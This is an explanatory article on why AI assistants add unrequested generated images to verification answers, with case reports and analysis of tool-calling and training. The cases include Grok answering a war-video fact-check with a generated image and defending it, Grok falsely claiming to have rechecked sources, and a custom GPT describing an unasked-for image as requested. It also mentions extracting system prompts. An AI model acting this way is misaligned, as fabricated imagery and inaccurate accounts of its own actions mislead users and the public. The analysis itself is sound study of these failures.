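# Unrequested AI-generated images in fact-checking answers

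## How an assistant comes to generate an image

In March 2026, open-source intelligence analyst Tal Hagin asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to verify a post claiming that Iranian missiles had struck Tel Aviv. Grok got the place and date of the video wrong and then replied with an image it had generated, The Irish Times reported in *AI’s war on reality*.

A verification answer is a reply to a user who asks whether a claim, photo or video is true, authentic or correctly described. An unrequested image is a generated image that the user neither asked for nor clearly implied wanting. Including one in a verification answer seems odd, since the user wants evidence about an event and a generated image doesn't record one. Assistants do this partly because of how developers connect the language model to other software, and partly because of how they train it.

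Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants, products built around a large language model, which is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. X users have been able to question Grok by tagging it in a reply since March 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the research group DFRLab had analyzed over 100,000 posts in which users questioned Grok this way about the first three days of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. To search the web or produce a picture, a model that writes only text needs a tool call, a structured request that makes other software act.

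### One turn, step by step

A model's context is all the text it works from when it writes. Before the user types anything, the developer has already put standing instructions, called the system prompt, and tool descriptions there. Each description gives a tool's name, what it does, when to use it and which arguments it takes. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, OpenAI's software inserts these descriptions into the system message in a syntax the model has been trained on. An assistant that always has an image tool available therefore has a description of an image generator in its context even when the user asks about a missile video.

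Then the user's message arrives, and the model writes either ordinary text or a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software reads the request, runs the search or the image generator, and adds the result to the context. The model may then answer or make another call. When the provider's own servers run the tools, several searches can happen before the user receives anything.

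A model asked whether a clip shows last night's strike might reasonably start by searching for a few words from the post. After the search, it can write its verdict, search again, or call the image generator. According to xAI's *Image Generation Tool* page for developers who build on Grok, the developer supplies the tool and the model "decides when to call it", writes the prompt for the image model, picks the aspect ratio and returns the picture with its text. OpenAI's *Image generation* page describes nearly the same arrangement, in which the language model revises the user's prompt before the image model receives it. In a verification answer, the language model makes up the whole scene because the user has supplied no image prompt.

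xAI's documentation shows what such a call leaves behind: an identifier, a status, the prompt as the model wrote it, and the picture itself. One example chains two tools, with a web search for the latest World Cup winner followed by a poster of the team. The user in that example asked for both. Nothing in the mechanism requires it. (The page is evidence about the developer product only. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) changelog logged it as new on August 4, 2026, about five months after Hagin's exchange, so it cannot settle how xAI had built the reply bot on X in March.)

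Image generators also come with safety checks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, a language model screens each request before it reaches the image model, and a second model then checks the input text and images, and the finished picture. All of these checks are for breaches of content policy, such as sexual or hateful material. OpenAI lists no check for whether the user wanted a picture.

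### Models that draw without a call

Some models generate images themselves instead of calling an outside image generator, so there is no image call for anyone to log or stop. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* guide covers Gemini models whose responses consist of parts, which by default can include both text and image data. For example, a guide to baking macarons comes back as alternating paragraphs and pictures.

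In *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues use special tokens to mark where an image begins and ends. Their model learns to produce these tokens as it learns to produce words, so it starts an image through next-token prediction. However, they note that most models able to generate both text and images work toward one type of output, fixed in advance. *UniWeaver* (November 2026) reports that such models still do not generally mix the two in a coordinated way on their own.

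*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Meta in which a model was trained to start drawing on its own. The starting point was BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in text and then waits for outside software to switch it to drawing. The researchers trained it on sequences in which the reasoning leads straight to an image-start token and then an image. Given the same input, the original model never produced that token. After training, one version produced it on 552 of 553 short drawing prompts, 33.2% of prompts in a benchmark called WISE, and none of 225 knowledge-reasoning prompts. In most of the remaining cases, the model answered or described the prompt in text. All these prompts were meant to yield an image, so the failures were missing images, not unrequested ones. The rates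 also come from the only surviving trained version, which is not the paper's main model. Still, they show that how often the same model drew depended heavily on how the prompt was written.

The same company can use both native drawing and tool calling. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as "embedded natively" in the model, unlike the earlier DALL·E 3. In OpenAI's current developer interface, a language model calls an image model as a tool.

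### The action space and the policy

An assistant's action space is the limited set of things it can do at any step. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, define it as the union of text tokens and tool calls, where each call consists of a function name and its arguments. For Grok, xAI's *Tools Overview* lists web search, X search, a code interpreter, image generation and search over a developer's own document collections. Using no tool is also an action. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), which trains models to pick tools for genomics questions, counts an empty list of tools as a valid choice.

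The tool-selection policy is the learned or written rule by which the assistant decides whether to call a tool, and which one. A learned policy is naturally a probability. Let *h* stand for the conversation so far, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the messages, and any earlier calls with their results. Then

π(text | h) + π(search | h) + π(image | h) + … = 1,

with one term for each tool. The model stores no such list of numbers. They follow from its next-token probabilities, because a tool call opens with different tokens from a sentence, and π(image | h) is the total probability of every continuation that opens an image call.

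A turn usually has several steps, and each is a fresh opportunity. If the probability of an image call at step *k* is p_k, given that none has happened yet, the probability of at least one image in a turn of *K* steps is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K).

A small probability of generating an image at each step does not guarantee a small probability for the whole answer. For example, if the probability were 1% at each of five steps, the probability of generating at least one image would be about 4.9%. In practice, the probability at each step changes as results come in, so the risk need not rise regularly with the length of the turn.

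The same question can therefore produce an image one time and none the next. A single screenshot of an unrequested image shows that the probability of generating one, π(image | h), was above zero in that conversation, but it gives very little information about how high the probability was.

The policy depends on both the model and its instructions, because *h* includes the developer's text. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a few sentences to the default system prompt of a standard tool-calling benchmark. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, the improvement on multi-turn tasks matched or exceeded what people usually credit to reinforcement learning. The benchmark measures task success rather than how readily a model generates images, but the result is a good reason to doubt that a rate measured on a bare model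 carries over to a product with its own system prompt. OpenAI advises developers to say in that prompt when to use each tool and when not to.

### Unrequested, unnecessary, misleading

An image nobody asked for is not automatically a mistake. Assuming it is conflates three properties, each of which can occur without the others.

An assistant's action can be welcome even if the user didn't explicitly ask for it. Hardly anyone who asks "is this real?" also asks the assistant to search the web, but almost all of them want it to. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 560 mentions of the fact-checking outlet Factnameh in Grok's replies, across 17 languages, by April 8, 2026. Presumably few of those users had asked for Factnameh by name.

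Whether a call is unnecessary depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues count a call as unnecessary if the model already knew enough to answer correctly, or if the call adds no information. They turn this into a condition for a justified call:

P(correct | tool) − P(correct | no tool) > (λ/R) × (extra cost of the tool),

where *R* is the reward for a correct answer and *λ* is the weight on cost. For a generated scene in a fact-check the left side should be about zero. The image model works from a prompt that the language model wrote, and it cannot learn from that prompt where a video was filmed. Two cautions apply. Zeng and colleagues' main experiments gave models a Python interpreter for mathematics problems, so applying the condition to pictures is an extension of their work. And the condition counts only correctness, while a diagram might help someone follow a verdict without making the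 verdict any more likely to be right.

An answer is misleading if it leaves the reader believing something false, which can happen even when an assistant has useful tools and uses them reasonably. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok repeatedly judged an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv to be real, based on accurate, current reports it had looked up from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. In contrast, a cartoon magnifying glass above a correct verdict misleads nobody, even if it is unrequested and unnecessary. A picture that a user did request can still mislead the next person who sees it.

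An assistant can generate a realistic scene of the disputed event that the user did not ask for and that adds no information about the event. A reader may take the image for footage or for confirmation. Such images deserve separate treatment from over-calling in general, which means calling any tool when the right response was to answer in text, ask a question or decline. A needless picture of a missile strike can affect what the reader thinks happened, whereas a needless search mostly wastes time.

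### What kind of image it is

Not every image in a verification answer is a generated one, and the kinds differ a good deal as evidence.

| Kind of image | How the assistant obtains it | What it can tell a reader about the event |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved photo | A search finds a picture that someone else took | What the camera recorded, if the source, place and date hold up |
| Annotated copy of the original | Code draws arrows, boxes or labels over the user's picture | What the original shows, plus where to look |
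| Map | Code or a mapping service plots known coordinates | Where places lie, but not what happened there |
| Chart | Code plots numbers | As much as the numbers do |
| Generated image | An image model renders a written prompt, sometimes with reference pictures | Nothing beyond what went into the prompt, the references and the model's training |

Pictures have to be sorted by how the software made them, because appearance is a poor guide. An image model can render a convincing map, for example. Google's guide suggests asking for a graphic of last night's Arsenal match, with a web search to supply the facts. The result is a generated image, even though the score may well be right.

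Annotated copies are the hard case. Code that draws a red circle on a frame leaves every pixel outside the circle unchanged, but an image model that "edits" the frame to add the circle may also alter other parts, including the missile being circled. OpenAI says its September 2026 model lets users change an image while "retaining more of the details", but that doesn't mean it retains all of them. Anyone checking afterwards with xAI's call records has much more evidence than a reader who sees only the finished reply, because new images and edits have different identifiers in the records, and searches appear as separate calls.

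### How training shapes the policy

Developers can withhold or block a tool. If they leave it available, training largely determines how likely the assistant is to call it, mainly through three methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations with good replies and adjust the model to make each token of those replies more probable. A tool call is a sequence of tokens in a reply, so the model learns to make tool calls in the same way. Anthropic reports that it optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the exact definitions of certain standard tools, and that Claude calls those tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. The model learns from the examples when to call a tool as well as how. If every training conversation with an image tool available ends in an image, the training data contains no examples of leaving the tool unused.

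Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, along with a judgment about which is better. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, paired answers that used few tool calls with answers that used many. Because the outcome depends on these judgments, image calls will become more common if raters like illustrated answers and nobody tells them to judge fact-checks differently.

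In reinforcement learning the model produces its own replies and a scoring rule rewards them. One common version, which Liu and colleagues study, samples a group of replies to one prompt and gives each an advantage,

A_j = (r_j − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable. For example, a verification question might get eight replies, four with the right verdict (reward 1, advantage +1) and four with the wrong one (reward 0, advantage −1). If three of the right replies and one of the wrong ones happen to include a picture, the update makes pictures more likely on balance, although the pictures contributed nothing. Over many prompts such coincidences should roughly cancel, but a reward based only on the verdict includes no penalty for pictures.

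When all the replies in a group earn the same reward, the formula sets every advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Liu and colleagues found this for up to 80% of prompts in their tool-calling runs. So even if the reward did penalize unrequested images, the model would learn to avoid them only from prompts where some of the sampled replies contained one and others did not.

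## Case reports of images nobody asked for

An assistant with an image tool can generate a picture at almost any step. The evidence that products in public use generate unwanted pictures comes mainly from user complaints. Most of the users who complained were writing software or asking everyday questions, but Tal Hagin was trying to check a war video.

### The Hagin exchange

US and Israeli forces attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and war footage, much of it fake or old, spread quickly on X. Users turned to the chatbot Grok to check whether it was real. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million that day, from a daily average of 1.27 million. On March 5, Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged people to use Grok to fact-check any post.

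The Irish Times reports that Grok got the location and date of the supposed Tel Aviv video wrong, then "doubled down on the error" by responding with an AI-generated image. When Hagin objected, Grok replied that generating an image "was to illustrate scale, clearly contextual", that it used real-time tools for accuracy, and that Hagin should "cross-check primaries [primary sources] yourself".

The newspaper does not name the account that posted the video, quote Hagin's request or complaint, or describe the picture, though Grok's defence suggests that it showed an attack or its damage. It also leaves out the full thread, the version of Grok, that day's system prompt and any record of tool calls. The full thread could show whether the image was unrequested. If an earlier message had asked for a picture of the strike, the image would be a requested one that appeared in an unsuitable place. Nothing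 in the newspaper's report suggests this, and Hagin's objection makes it unlikely.

On March 11 Hagin gave an email interview about fake war imagery to PolitiFact, a US fact-checking outlet. Hagin advised checking the sources a chatbot provides and never relying on its conclusions alone, but a generated picture gives a reader no source to check.

RTÉ also reports that open-source intelligence experts cited cases of Grok generating images of destruction. It doesn't name the experts, give examples or say how many cases there were. Hagin may well be one of the experts, in which case the two news reports partly describe the same event. RTÉ also doesn't say whether anyone had asked for the images, which X users can do. RTÉ asked X about Grok's fact-checking and got no response.

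The evidence of Grok's written errors is far more detailed. When users asked about a video of a burning building, Grok placed the fire in Tel Aviv, but RTÉ traced the footage to a fire at Glasgow's Central Station. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) reviewed Grok's handling of six pieces of war content and found errors in all six. In one, Grok identified footage of the bombed school in Minab, in southern Iran, as a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. The review focused on wrong verdicts and may have left out generated images, but it mentions none and so doesn't support the idea that Grok routinely illustrated its fact-checks. ASL19 later described replies about the war in which Grok correctly identified AI-generated material and cited professional fact-checkers.

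### Cases outside fact-checking

*Image generated without a prompt*, a 2024 thread on OpenAI's community forum, describes an older case involving a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up with extra instructions. A user asked it a business question and got an answer. Five minutes later, the user returned and found that the reply now included a picture. The accompanying text began "Here is the surreal landscape image you requested" and described a river of musical notes and a cat playing a piano. The user had not requested an image and worried about what the assistant might show patients, since it was meant for healthcare services.

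In a similar report in the thread, a model asked to summarize two blog posts added something random to its reply. One participant had stopped such images by writing "do not generate an image" into the instructions, and had added the problem to a regular list of things to test. Others asked to see the original conversation, but ChatGPT could not yet share conversations containing images. The text about the landscape reads like an answer to somebody else's request. A software fault that mixed up two conversations would explain it about as well as a poor tool-selection policy. OpenAI has since replaced the models involved, so the case is mostly of historical interest.

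The best corroborated reports involve Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The agent gained an image tool in a release that TestingCatalog dates to January 22, 2026, and Cursor suggested using it for interface mockups, product assets and architecture diagrams. In *Generating unnecessary images*, a user running a late-February build with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 selected reported that the agent made several pictures while generating code and then deleted them.

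Someone from support replied in the thread that this was a "known quirk". GPT-5.2 sometimes called the image tool on its own when it shouldn't, and a few other users had run into the same thing. Two more people then added their own cases. Some coding work does call for pictures, and the thread doesn't show what the first user was building. But someone on the product's side accepted the calls as mistakes and named the model, and no other case has both. *Grok 4.5 & Composer 2.5 image generation fails* shows that by August, Cursor was blocking image calls that its software judged unintended.

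In June 2026, users on X reported that ChatGPT produced strange, often frightening pictures when they asked it to "restore" an image without attaching one. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* describes a journalist's attempt to reproduce this. ChatGPT kept replying that there was no attachment, even when the journalist insisted there was, and invented scenes only after the journalist uploaded a blank white image. Gemini returned the blank image unchanged, but when nothing was attached it generated a series of random pictures, the third of which the site found too disturbing to publish.

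The users wanted a picture back, so these images were not strictly unrequested. They still count as over-calling, because the right response was to say that there was nothing to restore. Each product did that, or something close to it, in one of the two conditions.

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had also asked for pictures but got the wrong ones. In *Codex Image Generation Becomes “Infographic Locked” After a Render Error*, one user requested a cardboard cutout of a cartoon plant and received an infographic on an unrelated subject. Further requests produced more infographics. Another user wrote every prompt in Swedish, but the infographics always had English text.

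### What might have triggered the images

A trigger is a feature of the conversation *h* that raises π(image | *h*), the probability of an image call. The reports suggest four possible triggers, some much better supported than others.

| Possible trigger | Where it comes up | Who suggested it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | ChatGPT and Gemini, asked to restore an image | Users on X, then Android Authority | Documented in a small test |
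| Wording that demands an image | The same restoration prompt | The journalist | A guess |
| Bundled tool calls | Cursor's agent | The agent, when a user questioned it | Only the agent's own explanation |
| Earlier images in the conversation | Codex | Suggested by the run of infographics | A guess, with some informal tests |

Missing input is the best-supported explanation because the behaviour changed when Android Authority changed what it attached. But the test was small, and the two products failed in opposite conditions. The journalist also could not reproduce the behaviour that X users had reported from ChatGPT with no attachment. OpenAI may have changed something since then, or the behaviour may vary between runs.

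The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It included an instruction to create an image and the constraint "no questions", which discourages asking about a missing file, the most sensible response. Android Authority does not report comparing results with and without those words, which would test whether they mattered.

In the Codex thread, one user stayed in the affected conversation and tried other GPT models, other reasoning and speed settings, and prompts as simple as "a dog", but none of this helped. If several models produce the same wrong output in the same conversation, the cause is probably something they share, such as the conversation's history or the surrounding software. For the user with the cartoon plant, the problem seemed to go away after restarting the computer. If the restart had anything to do with it, that suggests the software was at fault.

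The bundling explanation is that an agent issuing several tool calls together might include an image call it would not have made alone. This is harder to assess because the only support for it in the Cursor thread is one user's account of what the agent wrote when questioned, and the thread contains no call log to check that account against.

There isn't enough information to tell which of these triggers, if any, led to Hagin's image. The post had a video, so the input was not missing. The wording of the request, earlier messages in the thread, or Grok's instructions at the time might have mattered.

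### From cases to rates

The reports involve xAI's Grok on a social network and OpenAI's models in both a chat product and another company's code editor, so it is hard to blame unrequested images on a single developer or interface. Cursor's acknowledgment matters because screenshots are easy to fake and most of these reports rest on one person's word.

Even several reports cannot establish how often unrequested images occur. Let *N* be the number of verification answers in some period, *u* the unrequested-image rate, and *s* the share of unrequested images that somebody reports in public. The expected number of reports is

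R = N × u × s.

Suppose 100,000 verification answers lead to three public reports of unrequested images. The rate of such images is 0.003% if users report every one, and 3% if they report one in a thousand. Nobody knows what share users report, so the rate can't be calculated from the number of reports.

The value of *s* probably also depends on the picture. Hagin, a professional, recognized a generated image and had grounds to object to it. Readers notice a cat playing a piano straight away, but a reader who mistakes a generated image for footage sees no reason to complain. The images most likely to mislead may therefore be among the least likely to appear in case reports.

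Forum activity is no better as a measure of how common the problem is. The thread on unnecessary images on Cursor's forum was last active on March 24, 2026, and a later listing showed four replies and 103 views. A thread about the opposite problem, image generation that failed to trigger, had 215 views. That doesn't mean missing images were twice as common as unwanted ones.

Grok's public replies on X are a more promising source, because researchers can collect them without waiting for a complaint. DFRLab found that users tagged Grok 353 times under one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport in June 2025, and that Grok responded 312 times. ASL19 tracked only the replies that mentioned Factnameh, over a full year. Daily mentions rose from three on February 27, 2026 to 214 on March 1. Collections like these provide the total number of replies (*N*), which a screenshot doesn't show. Researchers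 would still have to count the images in the replies and check whether users had asked for them.

### Asking the assistant why

Grok's remark about illustrating scale is the only explanation of Hagin's image that The Irish Times reports. It is tempting to treat it as a confession of motive, the way one might treat a person's answer to the same question. (Whether illustration would be a good excuse is a separate matter, for the rules on images in verification answers.)

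When a user asks an assistant why it made an unrequested image, the model receives the conversation so far and writes a likely continuation. Depending on the product, the conversation may include a record of the tool call and the prompt sent to the image model. The model can use that record to describe what happened and to infer a sensible purpose, as an outsider reading the same transcript could. The purpose it states may not have contributed to the image call.

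These cases give reasons to distrust what chatbots say about their own answers. The custom GPT's text falsely presented the landscape as something the user had requested. During the Iran war, Grok identified a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran as a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told it to revise its answer. According to RTÉ, Grok replied that it had "checked the sources again", named the BBC, Al Jazeera and AP, and repeated the error. It may have searched again, but its claim to have checked was no guide to whether the answer was right. In August 2025, when challenged over its misidentification of a photo of a starving girl in Gaza, Grok denied spreading fake news and said it based its answers on verified sources. It gave the same wrong answer the next day.

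A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior also depends on how people ask for it. After Android Authority's journalist criticized ChatGPT for inventing a scene, it replied that the criticism was fair and that it should have reported the lack of recoverable content. This was correct, but it did not explain why ChatGPT had invented the scene. In January 2026, a Grok "apology" for generating sexualized images of children circulated widely. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had prompted Grok to write it and that xAI had posted nothing. The apology said xAI was reviewing the matter, but the company itself had been silent for days.

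Developers can shape such answers directly. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded an instruction that xAI added for Grok in July 2025. When asked about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, Grok was to distrust third-party sources, rely on its own knowledge and avoid searching. It is unknown whether a similar instruction applied to the reply bot when it answered Hagin in March 2026.

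xAI did not rely on Grok's self-description when it needed to explain the chatbot's offensive posts earlier that month. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company described running "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible language in the instructions. An ablation removes one component and checks whether the behaviour changes. xAI traced the posts to three lines in this way. The company was investigating its own product and published only its conclusions, but the method was the right one, because it tests what happens when a suspected cause is absent.

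Models' explanations of their own behavior can still be useful. A model that has its tool descriptions in context can often list its tools correctly, and a call log shows whether it used one. Its explanation of why it used the tool is best treated as a hypothesis, but some of these hypotheses are easy to test. If Grok generates pictures to convey scale, they should appear more often when a disputed post is about the size of an attack than when it is about who said something. If bundling tool calls causes the stray images in Cursor, making the agent issue one call at a time should get rid of most of them.

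## What developers tell and train assistants to do

The picture Grok sent Tal Hagin was a malfunction if xAI had told Grok to wait for a request, but a bad result of an intended feature if xAI had encouraged it to illustrate its replies. Some developers publish their system prompts, and users extract others by getting a chatbot to repeat its instructions.

### Grok's prompts

In July 2025, the system prompt for the Grok 4 chat assistant included the line "If it seems like the user wants an image generated, ask for confirmation", and told Grok not to generate one directly. Simon Willison posted a copy of the prompt on GitHub on July 11 (simonw, 2025). Since Grok had to ask even when a user seemed to want an image, it presumably was not supposed to generate one for a user who showed no sign of wanting it.

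Willison pointed out in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) that a system prompt often amounts to a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it to stop. If that is true of Grok's system prompt, an earlier Grok generated images too readily. But xAI may just have wanted to save money on image generation.

The bot that replies to posts on X had other instructions, some of which are public because xAI blamed three lines in its July 2025 prompt for the bot's offensive posts that month. In one line, which Willison quotes, xAI told the bot to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat information already in the post. xAI concluded that the three lines had led Grok to set aside its core values to make its replies engaging, and to follow the tone of earlier posts in a thread. None of the lines mentions images, but a picture is an obvious way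 to make a reply engaging and add something the original post lacks.

xAI has not published the bot's prompt from March 2026, when it answered Hagin. The public repository where xAI keeps prompts for the chat assistant and the X bot was last updated on November 18, 2025, more than three months earlier. That was still the latest version in September 2026, although the company was updating its other repositories that month. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk had credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. Even then the repository was not fully reliable. Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed in July 2025 had never appeared there.

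The only copies of the prompts for later versions of Grok are unofficial. *Grok 4.1 Beta*, a summary on a third-party documentation site, still has the confirmation rule, along with a rule that generated images must not present incorrect information. The summary dates the model to late 2024 or early 2025, which can't be right, because the prompt mentions Grok 4, released in July 2025. The same site's summary of *Grok 4.2* lists a way to generate images but no confirmation rule. It reproduces only parts of the prompt, so it's unclear whether xAI dropped the rule.

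The most detailed copy is Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 4.3 Beta System Prompt* (2026), dated April 27, 2026. It has separate instructions for images that Grok finds and images that it generates:

| Action | When Grok should do it |
|---|---|
| Search for existing images | The request involves people, places, objects or news, and images add value |
| Show a found image in the reply | The reply shares news, makes recommendations or would otherwise benefit from visual aids |
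| Generate an image in the reply | The user requests one |
| Generate an image as a file | The image is a step toward something larger, such as a document, or needs several rounds of refinement |

If this copy is accurate, xAI wanted Grok to add photographs to news answers without being asked, but to generate images only on request. An unrequested generated image in a fact-check would then be a malfunction. However, the prompt ends with a general instruction to interweave visual components, which include generated images, "where appropriate to enrich the visual presentation". If Grok followed this instruction over the narrower rule, it might well illustrate a news answer with a generated scene. Deleting the instruction and rerunning the same questions would test this.

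The prompt also prohibits function calls in the final response, where Grok may use only these display components. A generated picture streams straight to the user. Grok apparently writes the image prompt as part of its answer and doesn't see the picture before the user does, so it can't notice beforehand that the picture shows the wrong city.

The reply bot probably didn't use this prompt. It covers a sandbox computer and tools for Word files, slides and spreadsheets, which suit a chat app much better than a bot that writes short public replies. The copy is also probably incomplete, because it lacks the lines about identity and policy that open other Grok prompts. xAI may therefore not have removed the confirmation rule, even though it is missing from this copy.

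Developers who build products on Grok have to write any rule limiting images to explicit requests themselves. The image tool that xAI offers them has a setting that can limit it to creating new images or to editing existing ones, but the setting can't limit it to explicit requests.

### Implicit generation at Meta

Meta has trained a chat model to generate images that users didn't request. It plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of it. Meta built the model from its Llama 3.1 language model for entertainment and social connection, and judged new versions mainly by how much people used them.

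The researchers distinguish explicit generation, in which the user asks for a picture, from implicit generation, in which the model "autonomously decides to trigger image generation" to enrich the conversation. They treat implicit generation as a tool-calling problem, in which the model has to learn when to call a separate image model and what prompt to send it.

For each training example, annotators judged whether a picture was appropriate at that point in the conversation and whether the image prompt captured the whole conversation, including earlier turns. Because these judgments are subjective, several people reviewed each example, and Meta kept only the examples with high agreement. The researchers don't report how many people reviewed each example, how much agreement they required or how many examples they discarded. They also don't report whether they kept examples where everyone agreed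 that a picture would be out of place, which a model needs in order to learn when not to generate a picture. Discarding disputed examples also leaves the model with little guidance on borderline cases.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that agreement among annotators matters more for testing a model than for training it. Three annotators each chose the more engaging reply in each pair. The researchers trained one scoring model only on the unanimous choices and another on a randomly selected annotator's choice for each pair. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the models picked the preferred reply 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, respectively, up from 66.8% before training. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

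To turn such judgments into behavior, Meta first trained preference models, which score replies. Given a conversation *x*, a preferred reply *y₁* and a rejected reply *y₂*, one version minimizes

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here *r* is the score, and the loss falls as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. If annotators consistently prefer replies with a picture when a pirate character describes its ship, the model learns to give such replies high scores. Because the conversation is part of the input, the model could in principle learn to give the same picture a low score in a fact-check, but only if its training data includes suitable examples.

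Meta then used preference models trained on image data to build datasets for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. Its general method for building the fine-tuning datasets was to sample several replies to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one if it passed a threshold. Reinforcement learning for engagement followed, but the researchers don't report whether its rewards covered image calls.

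In live tests, Meta randomly assigned users to a new version or the current one for seven days. One of its two main measures, engagement breadth, is the average share of evaluation periods in which a user engages at all. Version 9 introduced explicit generation and raised breadth by 1.7% over text-only versions. Version 10 added implicit generation and raised it by a further 2.1%. These are relative changes, so a 2.1% increase would raise an average of 20% to 20.42%.

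Nie and colleagues call implicit generation the primary driver of the second gain, but version 10 also contained other improvements, and they report no test that changed only implicit generation. Breadth is also a poor measure of whether people liked the pictures, because a user who writes back to object to one, as Hagin did, presumably counts as engaged. The researchers do not report whether users mistook the pictures for photographs, which matters much more for a missile strike than for a fictional pirate.

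Meta trained its model to make one kind of unrequested addition and to stop making another, depending on what it thought users wanted. When users wrote in Hindi, the model sometimes added English translations they hadn't asked for. The researchers treated these as a failure and collected corrective examples, cutting the rate from 64.4% to 1.1% on a deliberately hard test set.

In Meta's work on social chat, users often withheld a thumbs-up from an early clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer later, so models trained to predict thumbs-up favored wordy replies over questions. Meta decided not to use these predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. A developer that did use them would discourage the kind of confirmation that xAI's July 2025 prompt required.

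Nie and colleagues also found that the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, even though they had removed emojis from the text that the reward model scored. They attribute the rise to the chat model copying the style of earlier turns. Images might spread through a conversation in the same way, which would fit the run of unwanted infographics in Codex, but the researchers did not test this.

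### Rules on unrequested actions

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a principle added in September 2025 limits the assistant to what the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The agreement covers what the assistant may do, which intermediate goals it may pursue and what it may spend. OpenAI compares this to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. Under a second principle, the assistant should minimize and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones.

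OpenAI wrote these principles for agents that act in the world, so they don't exactly fit a picture in a chat reply. On a natural reading, someone who asks "is this real?" has implicitly agreed to a web search but not to an invented scene. The rule on irreversible actions matters more in a public reply on X, where other people may copy the picture before anyone deletes it, than in a private chat, where the user can ignore an unwanted picture.

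The October 2025 Spec (OpenAI, 2025) asks the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", rather than about everything. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in details of vague instructions on their own while carefully controlling side effects. It also commits the company to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A picture whose only merit is that it keeps people in the conversation fails this test, though it might do well on Meta's. The release notes for the latest update, on August 18, 2026, mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises but no change to the rules on scope or side effects.

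Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its Claude chat products. In May 2025, Willison reviewed the Claude 4 prompts and read the tool instructions in a leaked copy, because the published text left them out. Those instructions matter more for image generation than the published text does, because a tool's description is where a developer would normally explain when to use it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading systems.

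Google's developer guide includes an illustrated macaron recipe and generally favors adding pictures. That is reasonable advice for developers who have deliberately chosen a model that makes images, but it would be a bad default for a fact-checking bot.

### Initiative and restraint

The best argument for unrequested images is that people often don't know what help to ask for. Someone who has never examined a faked photo won't know to ask for an arrow pointing at a duplicated plume of smoke. Asking first also has drawbacks, because the user may ignore the question and, on X, has to post publicly again to confirm.

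Suppose the user wants an image with probability *q*. Let *b* be the benefit of a wanted image, *c* the harm of an unwanted one and *a* the cost of asking. If a plain text answer counts as zero, then

value of generating at once = qb − (1 − q)c

value of asking first = qb − a.

Generating an image immediately is better than answering in plain text only if *q* is greater than c/(b + c). Asking the user first is better than generating immediately if *a* is less than (1 − q)c, and better than plain text if *a* is less than qb.

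For the pirate character, an unwanted picture might do a quarter as much harm as a wanted one does good, so generating one immediately is worthwhile if the user is more than 20% likely to want it. If an unwanted picture of a missile strike does ten times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is about 91%. These ratios are illustrative, but any plausible ones would make the threshold much higher for fact-checks. We can therefore learn very little from Meta's engagement results about whether fact-checks should come with pictures.

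The calculation also covers only the user. By asking first, the assistant learns what the user wants, but this doesn't protect other people who later see the picture under a war video and mistake it for footage. The user's consent is therefore not enough for realistic scenes in public replies.

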